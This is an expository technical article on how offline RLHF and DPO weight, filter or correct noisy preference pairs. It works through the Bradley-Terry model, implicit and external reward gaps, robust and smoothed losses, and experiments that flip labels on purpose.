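# Weighting and Filtering Preference Data in Offline RLHF

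## How preference pairs train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on judgements about which of two responses is better. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). A person or another language model may provide the label. Offline RLHF trains a model on a fixed set of these pairs and generates no new responses during training. Any flaws in the set therefore remain throughout training, so researchers have tried giving some pairs more weight than others or leaving some out. They disagree about whether to favour pairs where one response is far better or pairs where the two are close.

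### Where the pairs come from

Three public datasets recur in this work. The oldest is TL;DR, a set of 64,832 human comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their raters carefully, and they report in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. About a quarter of the labels would therefore change if another careful person had supplied them.

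Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), comes from crowdworkers' conversations with a model that offered two responses at each turn. The workers picked the more helpful response or, in separate conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. This gave about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The interface also recorded the strength of each preference, but Bai and colleagues used it only to leave out the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal. The dataset is still in use, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on 70,781 of its pairs after a length filter.

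*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) uses a language model instead of human raters. It collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching et al., 2023) converted these scores into preference pairs by taking the response with the highest mean score as chosen and drawing the rejected one at random from the other three. It drew at random, rather than using the lowest-scoring response, to add variety and make the training task harder. The sizes of the quality gaps in this version of UltraFeedback therefore depend partly on how the pairs were chosen, even before any weighting or filtering.

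Later variants replace the responses themselves. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses versions of UltraFeedback in which a Llama or Mistral model wrote five candidates for each prompt and a scoring model picked the best and the worst. A pair is on-policy when the model being trained wrote both responses.

### The longer route through a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model rather than training their summariser on them directly. The reward model was a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single score, and it was trained to predict which summary a person would pick. The summariser (the policy) then wrote its own summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), updated the policy to increase its scores. A penalty kept the policy close to the reference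 model, a frozen copy of the model it started from. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing text unlike the reward model's training data, for which the scores mean little.

The procedure requires a lot of computing resources. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* that PPO needs four large models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a critic that estimates future reward. Two of the four change during training. Offline RLHF removes the sampling and the critic, and usually the reward model too. However, it provides no judgement of the policy's current output, because every label concerns a response that already exists.

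### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

Both routes rest on the same assumption about how raters choose. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the difference between two scores fixes the odds. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Then the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ is

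$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Even careful labeling can therefore produce flipped pairs, in which the label names the worse response as better. Under the model, flips can occur at any score difference but are most likely when the scores are close.

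Bai and colleagues checked the curve in 2022. They grouped held-out pairs by the difference in their reward model's scores and measured how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response. The curve matched these frequencies very well for a model trained only on helpfulness data, but a model trained on both kinds of data was slightly under-confident. Because these results are averages over many raters, they do not show that any one rater consults a single hidden score.

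To fit a reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, one minimises $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs. The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's own responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

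Direct preference optimization (DPO) collapses the two stages into one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known fact: for any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is $\pi^*(y|x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

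Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a difference that involves nothing except the probabilities that two language models assign to two given texts:

$$m_\theta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right].$$

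This is the implicit reward gap. The DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$ over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Many variants have followed, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) still describes this objective as the foundation of modern preference alignment methods.

### The weight already in the loss

Ordinary DPO may look as though it treats all pairs alike. Its gradient, the direction in which a training step changes the parameters, says otherwise:

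$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta m_\theta\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is an average over the dataset, and $\nabla_\theta m_\theta$ is the direction that widens the implicit gap by making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ scales this direction by a number between 0 and 1 that differs from pair to pair.

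Tunstall and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$. At that value, if training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowered that of the rejected one by 20, the implicit gap is $0.1 \times 30 = 3$ and the pair's weight is $\sigma(-3)$, about 0.05. If neither log-probability has changed, the gap is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If the policy has moved just as far against the label, the gap is −3 and the weight is about 0.95. When the gradients $\nabla_\theta m_\theta$ are of equal size, this last pair contributes about 20 times as much to the loss gradient as the first. They are seldom exactly equal, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and responses differ in length. The policy and the reference model are identical at the first step, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and the weights spread out during training.

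Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that without the weight, the language model could degenerate. But the weight depends only on the gap. A pair with a gap of −3 may be correctly labelled but difficult, and the policy has yet to learn it, or the label may be flipped, and the policy may have the order right. DPO gives the pair the same weight in both cases.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) concludes that DPO is more sensitive to noisy pairs than RLHF with a separate reward model, which can smooth out the noise. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive the training step for both DPO and a separate reward model and find the same sigmoid weight in each, so the loss would not explain a difference in sensitivity. Any smoothing has to come from how the reward model generalises to responses it was not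 trained on.

A small weight does not always mean that the policy ranks the pair correctly, because the implicit gap measures change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model puts the log-probability of the chosen response 50 below that of the rejected one, and training narrows the difference to 20. With $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit gap is again 3 and the weight 0.05, yet the policy still gives the rejected response a much higher probability. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from such cases that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the reference model is not too badly misaligned on any pair. Their claim may be too strong, since they acknowledge that the ideal RLHF policy would also favour the rejected response in these cases, and the algebra behind the DPO loss holds whether or not the reference model is badly misaligned.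 Still, a pair can almost stop contributing to training before the policy ranks it correctly.

### Two reward gaps that need not agree

Labels record which response won and leave out by how much. Methods that weight or filter pairs therefore need an estimate of the margin, and there are two common ones. The external reward gap is a separate reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The implicit reward gap is the quantity $m_\theta$ above, computed from a model that has been through DPO and from its reference model. When researchers use the implicit gap to sort data, they generally compute it once, with a helper model, and freeze it. The gap inside the DPO weight belongs to the policy in training and changes at every step. (Deng and colleagues leave out the factor $\beta$, which changes the size of the gaps but not their order.)

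On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the implicit and external gaps. Some pairs had a large positive implicit gap and a strongly negative external gap, and others had the reverse. But implicit gaps from two Llama models of different sizes agreed closely.

Some disagreement between explicit and implicit reward models is expected, since they have usually been trained on different data and only the implicit one measures change from a reference model. But they still disagree when the training data and the starting model are the same. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same pairs and found them about equally accurate on data similar to the training data. On less similar data, the implicit one was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 at most. Razin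 and colleagues (2025) found mixed results with six models trained on UltraFeedback. The explicit reward model ranked 75% of held-out pairs correctly and the implicit one 65%. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, the implicit one did better, with 72% against 62%.

One explanation is that an explicit reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of it, which captures much of its meaning, while the implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the specific tokens. In one experiment, researchers trained both kinds of model on a handful of fixed responses and then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly. The explicit and implicit reward gaps for a pair can therefore differ just because of its wording, and neither is necessarily the true one.

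### Four things to do with a doubtful pair

Suppose one of these gaps casts doubt on a label. One can give the pair less weight, soften its label, correct the label, or discard the pair. People often speak of all this as "handling noise", but the effects on training are quite different. A single formula covers them. Let $w$ be the weight given to the pair and $q$ the probability that its label is right, and replace the loss by

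$$w\,\big[-q\log\sigma(m_\theta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m_\theta)\big].$$

The pull towards the response labelled as chosen is then $w\,(q - \sigma(m_\theta))$. In ordinary DPO, $w = q = 1$, so the pull is again $\sigma(-m_\theta)$. Negative numbers in the table indicate a pull towards the other response.

| Treatment | Gap of 3 | Gap of 0 | Gap of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as it is ($w=1$, $q=1$) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
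| Halve the weight ($w=0.5$, $q=1$) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Soften the label ($w=1$, $q=0.9$) | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Correct the label ($w=1$, $q=0$) | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Discard ($w=0$) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reweighting keeps every pair and scales its gradient, as Wang and colleagues do when they multiply the loss by a power of the external gap. It doesn't change the gradient's direction, so a pair with a flipped label still trains the model the wrong way, even at half weight. The new weight also multiplies one already in the loss, which depends on the model's own gap. Doubling the weight of a pair at a model gap of 3 raises its gradient factor from 0.05 to about 0.09, still a tenth of the factor for an unadjusted pair at −3.

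Softening a label has comparatively little effect on the pairs that pull hardest, but it does limit how wide a gap training rewards. With $q = 0.9$, the pull falls to zero at a gap of about 2.2 and then reverses, whereas an ordinary label always rewards a wider gap. Correcting the label is the most drastic option. It is the right choice for a pair known to be flipped, but if the doubt was mistaken, it turns a good pair into a flipped one.

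Bai and colleagues discarded the pairs with the weakest preferences in HH, an approach called selection. A discarded pair can't mislead the model with a wrong label, but its prompt and good response are lost too. The model also takes fewer training steps unless someone compensates for the smaller dataset, and this complicates any comparison with training on the full set.

### How studies measure the result

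Most studies evaluate the trained policy with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judge compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. Judges tend to favor long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the usual remedy, the length-controlled win rate. A logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length, and the win rate is recomputed with the effect of length removed. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena-Hard works in much the same way on harder prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena. The judge is commonly a version of GPT-4, which also labelled UltraFeedback, so a policy trained on UltraFeedback is commonly judged by a model closely related to the one that labelled its training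 data.

RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, test whether a reward model scores the better response above worse ones. Success on these benchmarks does not necessarily carry over to tests of a policy's own responses, such as AlpacaEval 2, or vice versa. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which responses to pair, and trains both a DPO policy and a reward model on each resulting dataset. Pairs chosen by a method called DeltaQwen raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 32 percentage points over the base model, compared with 3 points for the original UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench 2, the DeltaQwen pairs raised the reward model's score by 10 points, while the original pairs raised it by almost 30.

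## What theory says about noisy and close comparisons

A label is most likely to be wrong when the two responses are close in quality. Close pairs may also be the most informative, since a model learns little from comparing a good answer with a useless one. Some researchers therefore favour pairs with large gaps in quality, some favour pairs with small gaps, and others recommend keeping every pair and changing the loss. Their arguments are all based on the Bradley-Terry model, and small made-up examples are enough to check most of the steps.

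### Random error shrinks the learned rewards

Deng and colleagues argue that labelling errors pull the learned rewards towards zero. They assume the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \omega^* \rangle$, where $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into a list of numerical features (for instance, the activations just before a network's last layer) and $\omega^*$ holds the true weight of each feature. The true reward gap between the better and worse responses in a pair is $g = \langle \Delta\phi, \omega^* \rangle$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the better response's features minus the worse one's. But the labeller perceives $g + \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a random error, and so prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(g+\zeta)$.

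Suppose the true gap is 2 and the error is $+1$ or $-1$, equally often. Without the error, the labeller would prefer the better response with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. With the error, the probability is $\sigma(3) = 0.953$ half the time and $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ the other half, which averages 0.842. The upward error adds 0.07 and the downward error subtracts 0.15, because the sigmoid flattens as it rises. A model that fits these labels learns a gap of $\log(0.842/0.158) \approx 1.67$.

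The general proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a function that bends downwards is lower than the function of the average. The sigmoid bends downwards only above zero, so the proof works only if the errors average zero and are small compared with the gap. Symmetric errors don't have to be small. For example, at a true gap of 0.5, an error of $\pm 1$ sometimes reverses the sign of the perceived gap, but the model still learns a positive gap of 0.40.

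The shrinkage makes the policy move less far from the reference model than it should. It doesn't alone teach the model to prefer worse responses, because in these examples the larger true gap always gives the larger learned gap. The ideal policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so if all rewards shrank to 84% of their true size, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.084 would restore the policy without discarding any pairs. But the shrinkage is not quite proportional. A true gap of 0.5 keeps 79% of its size, a gap of 2 keeps 84% and a gap of 4 keeps 90%. The proof shows that scaling $\omega^*$ down a little lowers the loss, but the best-fitting weights may also point in a slightly different direction.

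*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies how often a model trained for a limited number of steps misranks a new pair, meaning that its implicit gap has the wrong sign. In the paper's setup, prompts form two clusters that share a fixed pair of responses, and the response that is better in one cluster is worse in the other. If the clusters are tight and far apart and the dataset is large, the model almost never misranks a new pair, even when the share of reversed labels is only a little below one half. When the clusters are less distinct, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of reversed labels. That factor is 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. Tests on Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. The setup is much simpler than open-ended conversation, but the theorem shows that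 a model can rank nearly perfectly despite noisy labels and shrunken rewards.

Im and Li extend the result to labellers who act as if every gap were smaller by a constant factor, and who therefore make more mistakes on close pairs. The learned gaps then shrink by exactly that factor, and changing $\beta$ would fully reverse the shrinkage.

Systematic errors are more serious. If a labeller likes long answers, $\zeta$ depends on length, and a model that can detect length will learn that preference as part of the reward. Deng and colleagues count differences between reward models as a source of $\zeta$, and those differences are probably systematic to some extent. Systematic errors change the direction of the learned weights, so shrinkage no longer describes their effect.

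### What choosing large gaps does

Deng and colleagues recommend training on pairs with large gaps, for two reasons. First, the sigmoid is nearly flat at large gaps, so an error seldom changes which response wins. Second, selecting pairs by the gap the labeller perceived tends to favour pairs whose error happened to be positive. The labels on these pairs are more decisive than they should be, which inflates the learned rewards and offsets the shrinkage.

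In the example above, every pair has a true gap of 2, but the labeller perceives a gap of 3 for half of them and 1 for the rest. Training only on the pairs perceived at 3 gives a learned gap of 3, which is 1 too high, whereas training on all the pairs gives one that is 0.33 too low. Recovering a gap of exactly 2 would require keeping all the pairs at 3 and just under half of the pairs at 1. The right proportion depends on the size of the labeller's errors, which nobody knows in practice. Deng and colleagues describe a balance between shrinkage and inflation, but their argument doesn't establish where it lies.

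The offset also requires the gap used for sorting to contain the same error as the labels, which it usually doesn't. For example, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, but Deng and colleagues sort it with a separate reward model and with implicit gaps. If the sorting model's errors are unrelated to the labeller's, a large sorting gap doesn't indicate that the labelling error was positive, and the inflation disappears. Pairs with large gaps would still have fewer wrong labels, which seems the stronger argument for favouring them and doesn't depend on shrinkage.

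Deng and colleagues also warn that rewards grow without limit on separable data unless training uses regularisation or early stopping. Data are separable when some set of weights ranks every chosen response above its rejected one. Doubling those weights doubles every reward gap, which always lowers the loss. For a single pair, the loss is 0.049 at a gap of 3, 0.0025 at a gap of 6 and about 0.000006 at a gap of 12.

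Separable data may well be the normal case for a large language model, which has billions of parameters and sees most pairs with only one label. A pair with one label has no average of 0.842 to match, so the DPO loss favours a wider gap whatever the value of $\beta$ and whether the label is right or wrong. Rewards could then end up too large rather than too small, and choosing pairs with large gaps would make this more likely because they are easier to separate.

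### Why close pairs might teach more

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They compute implicit gaps with a helper model that has already been through DPO, and keep the pairs with the smallest gaps. One of their arguments is that DPO's own gradient factor, $\sigma(-m)$, is larger for pairs with a small implicit gap $m$. The other concerns entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If $p = \sigma(m)$ is the model's probability for the recorded label, the entropy is

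$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is largest when $p = 0.5$ and the gap is zero. Qi and colleagues conclude that pairs with small gaps provide both stronger gradients and more information.

| Implicit gap | Gradient factor | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The two measures agree for gaps above zero but diverge below it. Pairs with very negative gaps, where the model is confident that the label is wrong, have the largest gradients, but their entropy is low, as it is for large positive gaps. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this. They call negative gaps an undesirable sign of "preference inversion" and limit the gradient claim to "well-aligned" data with gaps of zero or more.

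Their selection rule has no such limit. It sorts the pairs by signed gap and, in the main experiments, keeps the lowest tenth. Whenever more than a tenth of the gaps are negative, the rule selects only pairs that the argument excludes. This is quite likely, since about 35% of held-out pairs had implicit gaps of zero or less in Razin and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback.

Pairs with negative gaps might still be worth training on if their labels were right, since the helper model would have failed to learn them. But flipped labels are also more common among these pairs. Suppose one label in five is flipped, and a helper model correctly identifies the better response in three pairs out of four, whether or not the label is flipped. The helper then agrees with 65% of the labels, as in Razin and colleagues' tests. Among the pairs with negative gaps, 43% are flipped, compared with 8% of those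 with positive gaps. Selecting pairs with negative gaps would more than double the share of wrong labels, and DPO would give those labels its largest gradients.

These pairs are also not necessarily hard to learn. Deng and colleagues found that the training loss fell about as fast on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones.

Another weakness of the gradient argument is that the factor depends on the policy's own gaps, which all start at zero. The helper's gaps therefore matter only to the extent that the policy later comes to resemble the helper.

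The better argument for close pairs is statistical. Fisher information measures how precisely one can estimate an unknown quantity from an observation. For one Bradley-Terry label and an unknown reward gap, it equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the true probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. This is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.045 at a gap of 3, so one label on an evenly matched pair provides more information than five labels on a pair with a gap of 3. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) compares the lopsided case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives similar advice based on an error bound with $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, which becomes very loose when raters are almost certain to prefer one response.

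Raters often pick the worse response in a close pair, but that doesn't weaken this case, because the Bradley-Terry model accounts for such choices and uses their frequency to estimate the size of the gap. Careless rating does weaken it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward gap by an attention factor and finds that the information in a label falls with the square of that factor, so half the attention gives at most a quarter of the maximum information. By the same formula, a label on an evenly matched pair carries less information than a fully attentive label at a gap of 3 once attention to the close pair drops below about 43%.

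However, knowing the exact gap of one pair is of little use to a policy, which requires weights that carry over to other prompts. In the linear model, the information that a label gives about the weights is $p(1-p)$ multiplied by the square of the feature difference (with many features, by the matrix $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$). Two nearly identical responses have almost no feature difference, so their label gives almost no information about the weights, however uncertain the label is. With a single feature, the information is proportional to $p(1-p)g^2$, which is 0.06 at a gap of 0.5, peaks at 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at a gap of 5.

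The information argument therefore favours pairs with a moderate gap, at least when there is only one feature. With many features, the ideal pair has responses that differ greatly in content but are about equally good. *Reviving The Classics* accordingly recommends a wide range of feature differences as well as uncertain outcomes. The implicit gap does not distinguish these ideal pairs from pairs of nearly identical answers.

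### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Another approach is to keep all the pairs and account for label errors in the loss. The standard model assumes that a rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the recorded label is then flipped with a fixed probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$, called the flip rate. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%. Some of that must be ordinary disagreement over close pairs, which the Bradley-Terry model already covers, but $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is adequate as an example.

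If the policy's implicit gap is $m$, the probability of the recorded label is now $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$. The negative logarithm of this is the exact likelihood loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply Jensen's inequality to move the logarithm inside the sum, which gives an upper bound:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

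This is label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). It uses the softened label from the previous section with $q = 1-\varepsilon$, so its gradient is zero when $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$. For a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this occurs at a gap of $m = \log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4 \approx 1.39$.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing gives a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels. To remove the bias, take a mixture $a\,\ell(m) + b\,\ell(-m)$, where $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label and $\ell(-m)$ is the loss for the reversed one. The recorded label is unreversed with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. For the average to equal the clean loss, the weights must satisfy

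$$(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b = 1, \qquad \varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)b = 0.$$

The solution is $a = (1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and $b = -\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At a flip rate of 0.2, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the reversed label a weight of −0.33. Chowdhury and colleagues call the result robust DPO (rDPO).

The table compares the pull towards the chosen response at four implicit gaps. The last column shows the gap a model would learn from unlimited labels on a pair whose true gap is 2.

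| Loss (flip rate 0.2) | Gap −3 | Gap 0 | Gap 1.39 | Gap 3 | Gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.56 |
| Robust DPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 2.00 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 2.00 |

The flips have already cut the learned gap from 2 to 0.99, and label smoothing shrinks it further because it has the same effect as flipping a fifth of the labels again. Smoothing helps in the more realistic case of one label per pair, where it stops the gap from growing without limit.

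Robust DPO has the opposite strengths. It recovers the true gap on average, but on a single pair its gradient always favours the recorded label and never falls below 0.33 in size. As the gap grows, the first term of the loss approaches zero and the second goes to minus infinity. At a gap of 10, the loss is −3.3. With many labels on the same pair, the reversed ones would limit the gap, but a typical dataset has just one label per pair. The loss estimate is also very noisy. At a gap of 3, the clean loss is 0.05, but Robust DPO estimates it as −0.95 from an unreversed label and 4.05 from a reversed one.

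Chowdhury and colleagues handle this by assuming that the implicit gaps are bounded, and their error bound grows exponentially with the limit. They also assume that the reference model's responses cover the relevant features well. For a policy with linear features, the error is then at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, with $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs. The correction removes the bias caused by flipped labels but can't recover the information lost, so matching the guarantee for clean data takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, or 2.8 times at a flip rate of 0.2.

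The exact likelihood loss deserves more attention than Chowdhury and colleagues give it. They reject it, along with smoothing, because its average differs from the clean loss, but its minimum is in the right place. It also has only a small gradient on pairs that strongly contradict the model. At a flip rate of 0.2, its gradient is largest at a gap of about −0.7, and at −3 it is an eighth of the gradient in ordinary DPO.

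### When close pairs have more wrong labels

All these corrections use one flip rate for the whole dataset. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic in *When Human Preferences Flip*, because the chance of an annotation error depends on what the annotator is reading. For instance, responses that are long or hard to understand take more effort to compare. If distraction and haste cause the most errors when the choice is difficult, close pairs will have more reversed labels than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and pairs with large gaps will have few.

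A uniform correction can then do harm even with unlimited data. Take a dataset in which half the pairs have a true gap of 0.5 and a flip rate of 0.35, while the other half have a true gap of 4 and a flip rate of 0.05. The average flip rate is 0.2, so one might well use robust DPO with that value. On the close pairs, the model learns a gap of 0.25, half the true size. On the others, raters prefer the better response 93% of the time, which is more often than a flip rate of 0.2 would allow for any gap at all. The loss has no minimum there, and the gap grows indefinitely. The correction is too weak where the noise is and too strong where it isn't. (Chowdhury and colleagues' own test on film reviews avoids the problem, since they removed the closest pairs and then flipped labels at a uniform rate.)

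Xu and colleagues instead estimate a flip probability for each pair from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards, and use it in the exact likelihood loss. A pair with an estimated flip probability of 0.5 has no effect on training. Above 0.5, the gradient reverses, which in effect corrects the label. They prove that, with accurate flip probabilities, training on the noisy labels has the same optimum as training on clean ones. A second theorem shows that these estimates converge quickly, but it assumes that the policy's preferences are already accurate, just as the first assumes accurate flip probabilities.

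This circularity is hard to avoid. If raters favour one response 70% of the time, the true probability may be 0.7 with no flips, or 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.25, and the labels alone don't show which. Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that, for classification in general, when error rates vary from case to case, learning from noisy labels alone is impossible without clean examples or strong assumptions. *RE-PO*, which estimates the reliability of each label during training, must also rely on some assumptions.

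Uneven label errors do less harm to ranking. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a broad class of such errors leaves the order of the probabilities unchanged. In the example with two flip rates, raters still prefer the better response in 54% of comparisons at the small gap and 93% at the large one. A model trained on these labels would get the sizes of the gaps wrong but their order right.

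### Where the predictions differ

The arguments differ most on pairs with negative gaps. Deng and colleagues' reasoning implies discarding them, Qi and colleagues' rule selects them first, and the exact likelihood loss keeps them but gives little weight to the most extreme. An experiment could remove all the negative pairs and then compare small positive gaps with large ones. If small gaps did well only with the negative pairs included, the gradient argument could not explain their success, because it covers only gaps of zero or more.

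If pairs with large gaps help because their labels are cleaner, their advantage should also grow as labels get worse and fade on a carefully labelled dataset. Selecting the pairs with the smallest signed gaps should work best on clean labels and get worse quickly as more labels are flipped. Studies that reach opposite conclusions on different datasets may therefore both be right. The theory behind the loss corrections instead implies that training on all the pairs should beat training on a subset, provided that the flip rates are accurate and something keeps the gaps bounded.

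Lowering $\beta$ is an easy way to test the shrinkage argument. If shrunken rewards are the main problem, training on the full dataset with a smaller $\beta$ should give much of the benefit of selecting pairs with large gaps. If wrong labels are the problem, a smaller $\beta$ should help little and may do harm, since the policy would also move further towards the wrong responses.

The information calculation predicts that pairs with mid-sized gaps do best, with a peak at 2.4. That figure is on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a gap of 2.4 means that raters prefer the better response 92% of the time. Reward models score on different scales, and an implicit gap depends on $\beta$ and on how long the helper model trained. A study that selects pairs with gaps near 2.4 on some other scale may therefore be testing close pairs or lopsided ones.

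## Experiments that corrupt preference labels on purpose

Several of these predictions depend on how many labels are wrong, which nobody knows for a natural dataset. Researchers can control this number by flipping a known share of the labels. They then train on the altered data and compare the result with training on the original. Nothing else changes, so any loss of quality must come from the flips, and researchers can plot its size against the flip rate. Natural errors may not do the same damage, because they may fall on different pairs.

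### How the damage grows

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) carried out an early systematic study in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They needed a starting dataset with no wrong labels, which human raters can't provide, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A much smaller language model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a simulated labeller compared them in pairs, making errors at a chosen rate. The tasks were summarisation on TL;DR and helpful conversation on HH. After DPO training, they used the "gold" reward model to measure the policy's win rate against the starting model.

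The simulated labellers made three kinds of error. Random noise flips each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise draws labels from the Bradley-Terry model with the gap between the two responses' scores divided by a temperature $\gamma$, so errors fall mostly on close pairs and become more common as $\gamma$ rises. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before the scores are compared, as an imperfect reward model might.

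At $\gamma = 1$, the stochastic noise model is the Bradley-Terry model. Given the temperatures Gao and colleagues list, this alone would produce a noise rate of about 21% on TL;DR and 29% on HH. Much of what they count as noise is therefore ordinary disagreement over close pairs.

The win rate fell similarly for all three kinds of noise and on both tasks. A ten-point increase in the noise rate lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The policy still beat its starting model more than half the time at a noise rate of 45%, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made the policy worse than its starting model.

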